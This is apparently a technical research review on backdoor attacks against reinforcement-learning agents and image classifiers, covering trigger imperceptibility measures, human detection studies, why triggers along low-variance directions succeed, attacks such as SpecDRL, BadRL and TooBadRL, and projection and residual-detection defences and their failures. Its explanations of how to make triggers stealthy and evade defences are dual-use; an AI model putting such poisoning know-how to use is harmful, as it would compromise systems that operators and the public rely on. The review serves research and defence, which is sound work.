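They also compared ResNet-50 with AlexNet, an older image classifier. Across 100 photographs, AlexNet was relatively more sensitive to changes in textured areas and ResNet-50 to changes in smooth ones. AlexNet is thus relatively sensitive in the areas where people have the most trouble noticing changes. Training both networks on pictures with altered textures did not remove the difference. When Feather and colleagues added adversarially trained versions, the principal distortions separated the networks by training method instead. The ordinary networks were relatively more sensitive to what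 looks like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were relatively more sensitive to smooth patches of colour or shading around edges.

People can therefore plainly see some changes that a network ignores, as with the terrier picture that Balasubramanian and colleagues' classifier still labelled a goose. Networks can also respond to changes that people barely see, such as the perturbations that mislead Pong agents. An attacker who chooses a direction because the network doesn't respond to it still has to check whether people can see the change.

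### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Testing viewers is slow, so researchers often calculate how similar two images are instead. The oldest common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It starts with the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. For pixel values from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match. PSNR takes no account of where the differences are or what pattern they form. It makes the same assumption as Berardino and colleagues' baseline, that every direction is equally visible, and their experiment shows how wrong that is.

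The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images in small windows. In each window it combines the match in average brightness and contrast with the correlation between the two patterns. It then averages the results over the image, and a score of 1 means the images are identical. A change of a given size lowers SSIM less in a textured window than in a smooth one, which roughly imitates masking. But standard SSIM ignores viewing distance, and because of the averaging, a conspicuous change in a small area can have little effect on the score.

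LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, runs both images through a trained network and measures how far apart their internal features are. Its designers chose the weight of each feature to match people's judgements of similarity. A lower value means a closer match. LPIPS can miss changes that its network ignores. Berardino and colleagues tested a similar measure, a weighted version of VGG16, which agreed well with people's ratings but predicted their thresholds for eigen-distortions poorly.

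Three changes to a plain grey image show how much the choice of measure matters. The image is 84 by 84 pixels, each with a value of 100. The first change adds 100 to each pixel in a three-by-three square in the middle. The second adds 4 to half the pixels and subtracts 4 from the rest, in a checkerboard of single pixels. The third does the same in stripes ten pixels wide.

| Change | Largest pixel change | PSNR | SSIM (8 × 8 windows) |
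|---|---|---|---|
| Small bright square | 100 | 37.1 dB | 0.98 |
| Fine checkerboard | 4 | 36.1 dB | 0.79 |
| Broad stripes | 4 | 36.1 dB | 0.88 |

The square has by far the largest maximum pixel change of the three patterns, but the best PSNR and SSIM. A viewer would probably disagree with all three columns. At 60 pixels per degree, the stripes have 3 cycles per degree, close to the peak of human sensitivity, so they would be easy to see, as would the square. The checkerboard has about 42 cycles per degree, near the limit of what the eye can resolve, and would probably be invisible, yet it has the lowest SSIM. Enlarging the image would make the checkerboard visible too, without changing any of the numbers in the table.

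Real images produce similar disagreements. When Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated their experiment on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the finished images differed from their targets by an average of only 0.03 (the root of the MSE) on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, but the largest single-pixel difference averaged 0.75.

Many papers try to guarantee invisibility by limiting how much any pixel may change, but changes within the limit may still be visible unless it is very small. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite an experiment in which Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87 percent of images, it was mathematically guaranteed that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter the classifier's answer. Tramèr and colleagues found changes within that limit that altered what people saw in the image, and the classifier's answers then matched people's only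 60 percent of the time.

### People looking for triggers

A more direct approach is to show people triggered images, as Nguyen and Tran (2021) did in *WaNet* with a trigger that slightly warps the whole image. They argue that people are good at noticing things that don't belong in a picture but bad at noticing small distortions of shape. They made triggered copies of 25 photographs of traffic signs, then asked 40 people to judge whether each of the 50 images was genuine. They repeated the test for four older kinds of trigger, and explained to the participants beforehand how each attack worked.

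| Trigger | Triggered images that viewers called genuine | Genuine images that viewers called triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| Second image blended in | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| Faint stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Artificial reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% |
| Warping | 38.6% | 17.4% |

The warp was clearly the hardest to spot, but viewers could sometimes see it. They flagged 61 percent of the warped images and only 17 percent of the genuine ones, whereas people who could see no difference would have flagged both equally often. Some warped signs were recognizable because a circle was not quite round or a straight edge was slightly curved. Nguyen and Tran call the warp imperceptible and point out that the 38.6 percent error rate on warped images is not far from the 50 percent expected from guessing, but that comparison leaves out the responses to genuine images.

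The older triggers also show that spreading a change over the whole image does not by itself hide it. Viewers noticed the blended image, the stripes and the reflection more often than the patch.

Later attacks were harder for people to spot. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) plants the trigger through an image generator's internal representation of the picture instead of through its pixels. The researchers told 20 people what triggers usually look like, then showed them sets of five images, one of which contained the trigger, using 200 sets from each of three collections. The participants chose the wrong image 80.22 percent of the time, compared with the 80 percent expected from guessing. This design is more informative than asking about one image at a time, because a viewer's general suspicion or trust can't affect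 the result.

In *Megatron* (2024), an attack on vision transformers, volunteers had the advantage of seeing the clean and triggered versions side by side. For about half of the image pairs, fewer than 48 percent of the answers were right, which is no better than guessing. The other half had higher rates, so people might still be able to pick out some of the triggers quite reliably.

The largest of these studies, *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), tested whether people can clean up training data. It used 48 specialists from three data-labelling companies and 16 attacks, not all of them backdoors. Each specialist checked 1,000 small labelled images, 100 of which had been tampered with. The specialists missed about 11 percent of the tampered images when the attack changed both image and label. When it changed only the image, they missed more than 86 percent, compared with the 90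 percent they would have missed by flagging a tenth of the images at random.

Most of the specialists' success evidently came from noticing wrong labels. A running agent's observations have no labels, so the 86 percent is the more relevant figure. However, the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and people might do better with larger ones.

Some claims of invisibility have less evidence behind them. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) offers a figure of clean and triggered images that its authors "find it difficult to distinguish". Nobody seems to have counted how often papers call a trigger "imperceptible" without testing viewers, relying instead on the authors' own impression, a similarity score or a limit on pixel changes.

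### When nobody watches the frames

All four viewer studies used still images, and in three of them the participants knew they were looking for tampering. Usually nobody checks an agent's observations for tampering. An agent that acts 15 times a second receives 54,000 observations an hour. If a person could inspect them all and had the same false-alarm rate as Nguyen and Tran's participants did with warped signs, they would wrongly flag about 9,400 frames an hour.

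Watching the agent live would be easier, but these studies tested people on still images. A viewer who follows the ball in Breakout sees the corner of the screen only in peripheral vision, which is less sensitive to fine detail, and so might miss a trigger there. But a trigger that appears suddenly might catch the eye. Studies of still images can't show which effect would be stronger.

Making a trigger hard for people to see still helps an attacker when someone has a reason to look. A reviewer might check the training data, an investigator might go through recorded frames after an accident, or a passer-by might wonder about a sticker on a road sign. But if nobody monitors the system's input images, people are no more likely to notice a plain grey square than a carefully hidden pattern.

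## How can an agent respond to a trigger in a direction it used to ignore?

An agent can respond to a trigger in a direction it used to ignore because tampered training changes the network's weights. The clean policy ignores the direction, but the policy that the victim ends up running can have a high gain in it. This explains how SpecDRL can place triggers in an agent's "least sensitive subspaces" and still, reportedly, work almost every time.

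### A policy with two weights

Suppose that normal images vary along two perpendicular directions, *u*₁ and *u*₂, with a standard deviation of 10 along *u*₁ and only 0.1 along *u*₂. A linear policy measures an image's position along each direction relative to the average image. It multiplies each position by a weight, called the gain along that direction, and adds the two results to get a score. The agent brakes when the score exceeds 15.

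The clean policy has weights (1, 0) and the backdoored policy has weights (1, 30). A trigger that moves the image by 1 along *u*₂ shifts the clean policy's score by 1 × 0 = 0 and the backdoored policy's score by 1 × 30 = 30.

The new weight also affects images without the trigger, because they vary a little along *u*₂. With a gain of 30, their standard deviation of 0.1 along *u*₂ becomes a disturbance of 3 in the score, which is small next to the score's ordinary standard deviation of 10. But if the attacker halves the trigger, the gain must double to 60 to produce the same shift, and the disturbance doubles to 6. The table assumes that positions along the two directions are independent and follow bell curves.

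| Trigger size | Distance from normal images | Gain needed | Disturbance on clean images | Brakes without trigger | Brakes with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean policy, size 1 | 10 standard deviations | none | 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 10 standard deviations | 30 | 3 | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| 0.5 | 5 standard deviations | 60 | 6 | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 standard deviation | 300 | 30 | 31.8% | 68.2% |

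The disturbance equals the desired shift divided by the trigger's distance from normal images in standard deviations (30 / 10 = 3). So an attacker who wants the agent to behave normally on clean images has to keep the trigger large compared with the normal variation along its direction, though it can still be small in absolute terms. A change of 1 is a tenth of the routine variation along *u*₁, and a viewer might well miss it, but almost no normal image varies nearly that much along *u*₂. A defender who knows how normal images vary can use this to project the change away.

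### Why clean training leaves room for a backdoor

Raising the weight on *u*₂ from 0 to 30 changes the score of a typical clean image by about 3 and that of a triggered image by about 30. Training on clean examples therefore does little to push the weight back down. If normal images did not vary along *u*₂, the policies with weights 0 and 30 would act identically on all of them.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines a classifier's "memorization capacity" as a measure of how much extra behaviour it can store without changing its answers on normal data. If images have *d* dimensions and the normal ones fill only an *s*-dimensional subspace, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least *d* − *s* for triggers that add a fixed pattern. For a camera whose two pixels always match, that is at least 2 − 1 = 1. The paper also gives an example where the capacity is zero, for linear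 classifiers on data that fill a convex body.

Researchers had applied the idea to agents before SpecDRL. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) describes earlier attacks in which the backdoored policy matches the original on the safe subspace and acts adversarially only outside it, where the agent never goes without the trigger. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024), which studies groups of agents that learn without a central controller, assumes that an attacker can add triggers only in the complement of the safe subspace. In these attacks, the trigger directions are those along which normal observations vary little, so "low sensitivity" means low variance.

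How faint such a trigger can be depends on how much normal images vary along its direction. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, call an attack successful if, as training data increase, the backdoored model's error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks as fast as a clean model's error. They prove that a trigger of any size succeeds along a direction in which the clean data do not vary. If the data follow a bell curve in every direction, the trigger needs a minimum length, whose square grows with the logarithm of the number of training examples. This is because more data make the clean model more accurate, and the backdoored model can only keep up if triggered and normal images overlap less. For a trigger of a given size, the best direction is the one in which the clean data vary least.

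In practice, "any size" is too strong. The claim assumes a flexible model with plenty of data, but ordinary training often penalises large weights, which limits the gain a faint trigger needs. Wang and colleagues also tested a small patch in the corner of photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. When they raised the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30, the model's accuracy at giving the attacker's label to triggered images rose from 0.87 to 0.99, and its accuracy on clean images rose from 0.90 to 0.93. The halved trigger in the table above also does worse on both measures.

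They also compared how much four known attacks change each dimension of the image, relative to how much that dimension normally varies. The warping trigger that Nguyen and Tran showed to viewers changed low-variance dimensions relatively more than a plain patch did, and so did two newer attacks. Nguyen and Tran wanted to fool human viewers, so they may have arrived at low-variance directions without looking for them. The comparison can't show that these attacks work because they change low-variance dimensions.

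### Low variance matters more than low gain

In the two-weight example, normal images hardly vary along *u*₂, and the clean policy ignores that direction. The simulation in which Wang and colleagues tested their theory has the same overlap. The trigger worked best at right angles to the line joining the two classes of data. The data varied least in this direction, which was also useless for telling the classes apart.

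*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) separates how strongly a classifier responds to a direction from how much the data vary along it, though it doesn't describe its result in these terms. The paper analyses linear classifiers whose training penalises large weights. Its main theorems cover only trigger directions unrelated to the difference between the classes, to which a clean classifier doesn't respond. Among these directions, the attack is most effective where the data vary least.

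Suppose normal images also vary along a third direction, *u*₃, with a standard deviation of 10, perhaps because of drifting clouds, and the clean policy gives *u*₃ a weight of zero. A trigger of size 1 along *u*₃ also needs a gain of 30, but the disturbance on clean images is then 300, compared with 3 along *u*₂. The agent would brake for no reason about half the time, and its owner would surely notice. Only *u*₂ is useful to an attacker with a small trigger, but a search for low-gain directions, such as one based on the smallest singular values of the Jacobian, can't distinguish it from *u*₃ because the clean policy ignores both equally.

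Low variance does not guarantee low gain either, as the two-pixel camera example showed. If images never vary along a direction, training provides no signal for changing the weight there, so it may stay at its random starting value.

In the classifiers that Flynn and colleagues study, the trigger direction contributes its own variance times the squared gain to the score's variance. In the worked example, this is 0.1² × 30² = 9, which is the square of the disturbance of 3 and about 8 percent of the total variance. In a classifier for two of the CIFAR-10 classes, the calculated share was below half a percent. A backdoor can therefore have very little effect on how a model's scores vary on clean data. Flynn and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on the same two classes and placed the trigger along directions with different variances. The attack success rate was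 again highest where the photographs varied least, so the pattern extends beyond linear models.

Training with a stronger trigger can also make the attack less successful, which is the consequence the paper's title refers to. If tampered training uses a trigger of size 2, a gain of 15 is enough to move the score by 30. If the trigger shown later is only size 1, because a sticker can only be so big, the score shifts by only 15. In both the theory and the ResNet-18, the attack's success with a fixed test trigger peaked at a moderate training strength and then declined.

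All this work concerns classifiers. An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so even a small disturbance could lead it into situations that are rare in normal play, where the original variances no longer apply. The agent might also correct a small error at the next step. The proofs do not establish whether either would happen.

### Responses with a threshold

A deep network can avoid much of the disturbance that occurs in a linear policy. A ReLU unit could output zero until the position along *u*₂ passes 0.5, then rise steeply enough to reach 30 at a position of 1. Fewer than one normal image in three million would reach 0.5, so the backdoor would almost never affect clean behaviour. This works less well when the trigger is closer to normal images. With a trigger of size 0.2 and the threshold halfway, at 0.1, about 16 percent of normal images would cross it.

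A threshold also makes the backdoor harder to measure. At a typical normal image the unit is off, so the local gain is zero in both the backdoored and the clean policy. A defender who compares their Jacobians at clean images could therefore find no difference, even in the trigger direction.

### What SpecDRL reports

*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* presented SpecDRL at the ICML 2026 conference in an attempt to improve on "outer-loop" attacks, which Rathbun and colleagues introduced in *SleeperNets*. An outer-loop attacker waits until a training episode, such as one game, is complete and then chooses what to alter before the policy learns from it, instead of deciding at each step (*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, 2026).

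Besides placing triggers, SpecDRL chooses influential moments to tamper with and adjusts rewards. Across 12 Atari games, its attack success rate was nearly 100 percent, and the agents still performed well when no trigger was present. The agents also learned the backdoor faster, although the abstract gives no figure.

A success rate near 100 percent is weak evidence for SpecDRL's trigger placement, because Kiourti and colleagues' grey square had already done as well. The square was also in a low-sensitivity direction by two of the three senses, low variance and low gain, but anyone can see it. SpecDRL's placement is therefore an advance only if its triggers are harder for people to see or for programs to detect, and the abstract is vague on both points. It mentions "perceptual stealth" but no test with viewers and no similarity score. It also names no detector that the attack evaded, though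 the lay summary calls the attack "hard to spot".

The abstract doesn't define sensitivity either. The phrase "least sensitive subspaces of the state manifold" could refer to variance, since the state manifold is presumably the set of observations that occur in play. If so, the results on classifiers would help explain why the agent learned the backdoor faster, and projection would be an obvious countermeasure. "Sensitive" more naturally refers to gain, but then some of the chosen directions might resemble *u*₃, where a faint trigger has a serious drawback. The "perceptual blind spots" could be the network's or a human viewer's.

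The faster learning doesn't establish which of these readings is correct, because the choice of moments could also have caused it. A better test would compare triggers of equal size in low-variance, low-gain and random directions, keeping everything else in the attack fixed. The abstract reports no such comparison.

Adjusting the rewards may hide the attack from someone who examines the training records, but it does not hide the trigger in the image. Many agents learn to estimate the value of each situation, meaning the total reward they can expect from there on. The value of one moment should roughly equal the reward received plus the discounted value of the next moment. Crude tampering with rewards can upset this relationship and leave odd patterns in the training records. SpecDRL keeps the inconsistency within a set tolerance and limits how far total reward can drift.

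### Triggers in influential inputs

Other attackers do the opposite and place the trigger where the policy already responds strongly. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for the single most influential number in the agent's observation. They use the Shapley value, a game-theory method that divides credit among team members by averaging the difference each one makes to the team's result across the possible teams. Here the members are the numbers in the observation, and the result is the policy's output.

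With PPO, a common training algorithm, the attack success rate reached 99.9 percent on Acrobot, 98.3 percent on Hopper, 98.0 percent on BipedalWalker and 97.1 percent on Pendulum, while normal performance stayed close to that of clean agents. When Li and colleagues varied the trigger's position and value, some combinations worked well and others failed completely or ruined the agent's normal behaviour. This is good evidence that placement matters, but not that influential inputs are always better. In all four tasks, which simulate pendulums and robots, the agent observes a short list of measurements. Pendulum has only three, all relevant to the task, so an attacker can't use idle inputs like the thousands of idle pixels in an Atari game.

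In the two-weight example, *u*₁ is the influential direction. Moving an image by 30 along it shifts the score by 30 even without tampering, so the change is an adversarial example. A trigger in an influential input may therefore work partly because of a weakness that the clean agent shares, which makes Kiourti and colleagues' check on an untampered agent even more important for such triggers.

Raising the gain along *u*₁ by using a weight of 2 would make a trigger of size 15 large enough, but the policy would then brake on 22.7 percent of clean images instead of 6.7 percent. Halving the trigger along *u*₂, from 1 to 0.5, raised that share only from 7.5 to 9.9 percent. A network with thresholds could again do better. But if the attacker ties the new behaviour to a range of values that normal observations sometimes reach, the backdoor will occasionally activate without a trigger. With a threshold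 three standard deviations above the average, this would happen in about one observation in 740.

But such a trigger may look statistically ordinary. The trigger of size 30 along *u*₁ is only three standard deviations from the average, compared with ten for the trigger of size 1 along *u*₂. Projection onto the safe subspace would not remove it, because normal images vary widely along *u*₁. Li and colleagues say that their triggers resist common methods of detection and removal. However, a person might see a change of 30 more easily than a change of 1.

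*BadRL*, by Cui, Han and colleagues, attacks only at influential moments, which it identifies by their attack value. This is the difference in expected future reward between the best action and the action the attacker wants. At the start of a game of Breakout, a wrong move has almost no effect, but when the ball is about to pass the paddle, it loses the player a life. SpecDRL also selects influential moments, but it differs from BadRL in where it puts the trigger in the image.

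BadRL fits a separate trigger to each observation, chosen so that training on triggered images changes the network in much the same way as training on clean ones. Cui and colleagues argue that ordinary training on the game therefore reinforces the backdoor. A backdoor in an unused direction instead lasts because clean training hardly changes the weights it depends on.

Cui and colleagues report that their attack, BadRL, succeeds almost 100 percent of the time after tampering with only 0.003 percent of training steps, about an eighth of the 0.025 percent they give for Kiourti and colleagues' attack. They also say that the triggers could evade leading defences. The reduction in tampering can't all be attributed to the fitted triggers, because BadRL also selects more carefully which steps to alter. Still, rarer triggers are harder to find by sampling, since someone who checked 1,000 randomly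 chosen training observations would have about a 3 percent chance of seeing a BadRL trigger, compared with 22 percent at the older attack's rate. But the trigger may be obvious to an inspector who opens an altered image, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their limit on the number of altered steps gives no guarantee against visual inspection.

Fitting the trigger to each observation also requires the attacker to read and alter the agent's input while the agent runs, which a printed sign can't do. A sign also can't easily produce a faint pattern along a chosen low-variance direction, because the pattern may span the whole image and the sign covers only part of it. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* notes that an attacker targeting a real robot may control part of what the camera sees but none of the readings from other sensors. Its attack uses printable triggers and outperformed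 earlier attacks on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

An attacker who can alter the pixels directly has more freedom, but the network must still respond more strongly to a fainter trigger. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that this is why triggers that are invisible in the image can stand out more than visible ones in a network's internal features.

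## Can a defender catch such triggers by checking the directions normal images do not use?

A defender can detect such triggers, and often remove them, if they lie in directions that normal images don't use. The defender deletes everything in those directions before passing the image to the agent, and can use the amount deleted to flag suspicious images. The method fails when the trigger consists of changes that also occur in normal images, and it can delete details that the agent needs.

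### How the defence works

In Bharti and colleagues' defence, the user first runs the suspect policy where nobody can insert a trigger. The user keeps one observation from each of *n* games so that the observations are independent, although about 2*n* correlated observations also worked in the experiments.

The user then subtracts the average observation from each one and computes the covariance matrix,

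Σ = (1/*n*) (*s*₁*s*₁ᵀ + … + *s*ₙ*s*ₙᵀ),

where each *s* is an observation after the subtraction. The matrix has one entry for every pair of pixels, which measures how they vary together. For the two-pixel camera that recorded (10, 10), (20, 20) and (30, 30), the subtraction leaves (−10, −10), (0, 0) and (10, 10), and all four entries of the matrix are about 67. One eigenvector lies along the diagonal and has an eigenvalue of 133. The other lies across it and has an eigenvalue of 0. These eigenvalues are the variances along the two directions.

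The user sorts the eigenvectors by eigenvalue and keeps the top *d*, which span the safe subspace, while the rest span its complement. A small program between the camera and the policy then projects every observation onto the safe subspace. The user does not need to change the policy's weights or see them.

### What the guarantee covers

Bharti and colleagues prove that the defence works if the attacker adds triggers only in the complement. The attacker may choose a new trigger at every step, based on everything that has happened so far, but the triggered observations must have a limited average length. Clean observations must stay within a fixed distance of the safe subspace and rarely take extreme values. The policy must also respond fairly smoothly. If two observations are a distance *r* apart, their action probabilities may differ by at most *L* × *r* in total. Then, with high probability,

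V_best − V_defended ≤ *L* × *R* / (1 − γ)² + ε.

V_best is the best policy's expected total reward without triggers, with rewards discounted by a factor of γ for each future step. V_defended is the suspect policy's expected total when the attacker uses triggers and the user removes them by projection. *R* is the square root of the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, which measures how much the projection typically removes from a clean observation.

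The term with *R* comes from that lost detail, and more data does not reduce it. It is zero if clean observations never enter the complement. The other term, ε, comes from estimating the safe subspace from a limited sample. The estimate is slightly tilted, so a little of the trigger gets through, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The trigger has no term of its own because an exact projection removes it completely.

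The guarantee is very loose as a forecast. Bharti and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 no policy can earn more than 100 in total. But 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so the guarantee rules out complete failure only if *L* × *R* is below 0.01. According to their abstract, the required number of clean observations grows with *D*/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), where *D* is the number of pixel values. For a Breakout observation and an error ε of 10, this expression is 28 billion before any other factors are included, but tens of thousands of observations were enough in practice.

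Faint triggers weaken the guarantee further. If a trigger of length *r* switches the policy from certainty about one action to certainty about another, the probabilities change by 2 in total, so *L* is at least 2/*r* and *L* × *R* is at least 2*R*/*r*. The guarantee therefore depends on the trigger's length relative to the normal variation in the complement. A similar ratio limited the attacker in the two-weight example.

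### Results on Atari games

Bharti and colleagues tested the defence on one agent that played Boxing from the console's memory and another that played Breakout from the screen. The Boxing agent received 32 numbers, eight bytes from each of the last four time steps. The trigger set one unused byte to its maximum of 255, and the agent then walked up to its opponent and took punches without fighting back. In Breakout, a six-by-six-pixel square made the agent stop moving.

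In both games, the projected agent eventually scored as well with the trigger present as the unprotected agent did without it. Boxing took at most 24 clean observations, while the Breakout tests used up to 36,864. Breakout needed more partly because *n* observations can reveal at most *n* directions. Its safe subspace had about 20,000 dimensions, so the user needed at least that many observations to find it.

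Performance also depended on *d*. The agent lost information it needed if *d* was too small, and the trigger could reach the agent again if *d* was so large that the safe subspace included directions from the complement. Bharti and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in the eigenvalues, which came after dimension 24 of 32 in Boxing and near dimension 20,000 of 28,224 in Breakout. They kept every direction with an eigenvalue of at least 10⁻¹⁰, so they discarded only directions that clean observations practically never used.

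The results are averages over four trials of only five games each. Projection did much worse in a larger test that Yu and colleagues later ran as a comparison for their own defence, with 1,000 rounds for each average score.

| Game | No trigger, no defence | No trigger, projection | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 212 | 33 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 282 | 114 | 429 |
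| Seaquest | 1,663 | 902 | 141 | 825 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the method performs poorly, and the agents' scores were indeed low. But with projection in place, the trigger made little difference in Breakout and Seaquest, and in Space Invaders the agent scored higher with the trigger than without it. The projection had evidently removed most of the trigger's effect. The agents lost points because the projection also damaged ordinary images.

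Too little calibration data may explain the damage. In a separate timing test, Yu and colleagues calibrated the method on ten games of at most 2,000 steps each. If they did the same here, they had at most 20,000 closely related frames, which may be too few to find all the directions the agent needs.

The method is also slow. In the timing test, preparation took 56 minutes, and 1,000 games then took 77 minutes with projection, compared with 14 minutes without it. Vyas and colleagues report that their run took several days, longer than training the agent. A projection stored as a full matrix needs nearly 800 million multiplications for every Breakout observation, and preparation time grows with the cube of the number of pixel values.

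### Using the deleted part as an alarm

Bharti and colleagues only remove triggers, but the same calculation can detect them. *ORAN-DEFEND* measures the residual, the distance between an observation and its projection. For the two-pixel camera, the clean image (20, 20) has a residual of 0. The triggered image (24, 16) projects to (20, 20), so its residual is 5.66.

Real observations always have some residual, so the detector needs a threshold. *ORAN-DEFEND* sets it at the level that 1 percent of the clean calibration observations exceed. The controllers it protects make decisions at intervals of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, so at that false-alarm rate an operator would get between 36 and 3,600 false alarms an hour. The projection cleans every observation, whether or not the alarm goes off.

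A trigger may lie partly in the safe subspace and partly in the complement. The complement share of a trigger Δ is the length of its part in the complement divided by its full length:

complement share = ‖Δ_complement‖ / ‖Δ‖.

Suppose a trigger moves an image by 3 along a safe direction and by 4 along a direction in the complement. Its total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the complement's share of the length is 4/5 = 0.8. *ORAN-DEFEND* calls this share the "energy fraction", although energy usually means squared length, which would give 16/25 = 0.64.

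The projection removes the component of length 4 and leaves the component of length 3, so 60 percent of the trigger's length remains even though the share is 80 percent. In general, the remaining fraction is √(1 − share²). A share of 50 percent leaves 87 percent of the length, so the share has to be close to 100 percent before projection removes nearly all of it.

### A test on radio telemetry

*ORAN-DEFEND* tested both the projection and the alarm on its mobile-network controllers, which receive radio measurements instead of images. Each observation contains 160 numbers, from eight measurements such as data rates, error rates and signal strength taken over 20 time steps. The agent can either maintain the quality of service or degrade it. The researchers adapted four attacks: Kiourti and colleagues' TrojDRL, Cui and colleagues' BadRL, SleeperNets, and Q-Incept, which inserts artificial experiences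 into the records the agent learns from.

In the main test, all triggers lay in the complement. Projection restored 100 percent of the reward lost to each attack. The residual detector had an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks triggered observations above clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

The perfect recovery follows largely from how the researchers built the triggers. They took a change to the measurements, removed the part that lay in the safe subspace and used the rest as the trigger, so projecting onto that subspace necessarily removes it. The detection result is more informative because clean observations also have residuals, and detection required distinguishing the triggers from them.

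The task also required little information from the observations. A good controller always chooses to maintain service, so it can succeed even if the projection deletes most of what it observes. Recovery stayed at 100 percent when the researchers estimated the safe subspace from only eight clean observations, which can span at most eight of the 160 directions. A Breakout agent that lost so much detail could hardly follow the ball. Yu and colleagues' scores are therefore a better guide to how much performance an agent that depends on images loses under projection.

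### When part of the trigger looks normal

The researchers then used the whole change as the trigger, including the part in the safe subspace. The table shows the complement share for each attack, the fraction of the trigger's length that survives projection, and the recovered reward. It also includes results for an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs its input.

| Attack | Complement share | Length left after projection | Recovery with projection | Recovery with autoencoder |
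|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.0% | 100% |

Projection failed almost completely against Q-Incept and TrojDRL and did little against SleeperNets. Another comparison in the paper gives 7.5 percent for SleeperNets instead of 22.1, so the exact figure is not very stable. *ORAN-DEFEND* concludes that the complement share is the "sole predictor" of recovery. Four attacks don't justify that conclusion, because each had its own backdoored policy, and one policy may respond to a weakened trigger that another ignores. A better test would vary the share for a single attack.

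Research on image classifiers also suggests that geometry isn't the whole explanation. In *INSTANTFORGET*, Yu (2026) projected a ResNet-18's internal features instead of the input pixels, using matching clean and triggered examples that a real defender would not have. This worked mainly against a patch trigger. The attack success rate stayed at 68 percent for Nguyen and Tran's warp, 89 percent for a blended image and 94 percent for faint stripes. A mismatch between subspaces did not explain these failures.

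The projection and the residual detector in *ORAN-DEFEND* both failed. The detector's AUROC was 0.62 for SleeperNets, 0.52 for Q-Incept and 0.53 for TrojDRL. For TrojDRL, the average residual was lower on triggered observations than on clean observations. This can happen because the trigger changes with the measurements and may cancel some of their ordinary variation in the complement.

A small neural network did far better, with an AUROC of 1.00 for all four attacks. It used features such as ratios between measurements and checks on whether they were physically consistent. But it almost certainly learned from labelled triggers. The researchers cross-validated it on clean and triggered observations, holding out whole episodes for testing. This normally means training on examples of both kinds, though the researchers don't say so outright. The perfect score shows that triggered observations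 differ from clean ones in a way a program can learn, but a defender who has never seen the trigger might not find that difference.

The autoencoder's results are more relevant to such a defender because the researchers trained it only on clean observations. It compresses the 160 numbers to 24 and rebuilds them, so it tends to reproduce normal patterns and lose unusual ones. Bharti and colleagues point out that their projection is a special case of an autoencoder. An autoencoder that isn't restricted to straight lines and flat planes can also learn that some combinations of individually normal values don't occur together. The tested autoencoder recovered at least 94.7 percent of the lost reward for every attack. However, nobody had designed these triggers to get past an autoencoder, and the controller's task is so simple that much of the damage from imperfect reconstruction wouldn't show.

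### When triggers get into the calibration data

All these methods need clean observations, and a defender may be wrong about which ones are clean. *ORAN-DEFEND* tested the effect of such mistakes by estimating the safe subspace from data in which 10 percent of the observations contained triggers. Triggers in the complement of that subspace still caused no lasting harm, and recovery remained at 100 percent for all four attacks.

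With the whole change as the trigger, recovery from BadRL fell from 99.9 percent to zero. Triggered observations add variance along the trigger's direction. If they add enough, that direction becomes one of the top *d* and the defence treats the trigger as normal. For the two-pixel camera, a few images such as (24, 16) in the calibration data would add some variance across the diagonal, and a user who kept every direction with any variance would keep that one too.

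Contamination didn't always make recovery worse. Recovery from Q-Incept rose from zero to 33 percent, and the paper doesn't explain why. The BadRL result is still a serious concern, because BadRL was the only one of the four attacks that projection had defeated when part of the trigger lay in the safe subspace.

### The missing brick

Vyas and colleagues call their missing brick an in-distribution trigger. Its elements look normal in the environment but almost never occur together unless someone arranges them. Apart from the choice of trigger, they planted the backdoor the same way Kiourti and colleagues did.

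With the square trigger, the agent's score after projection was higher than its normal score without a trigger. With the missing brick, the score did not improve, no matter how many clean observations were used to build the safe subspace. Changing the number of dimensions also made little difference. The score improved slightly above 25,000 dimensions, but the projection deletes very little there, so the agent may simply have benefited from less distorted images.

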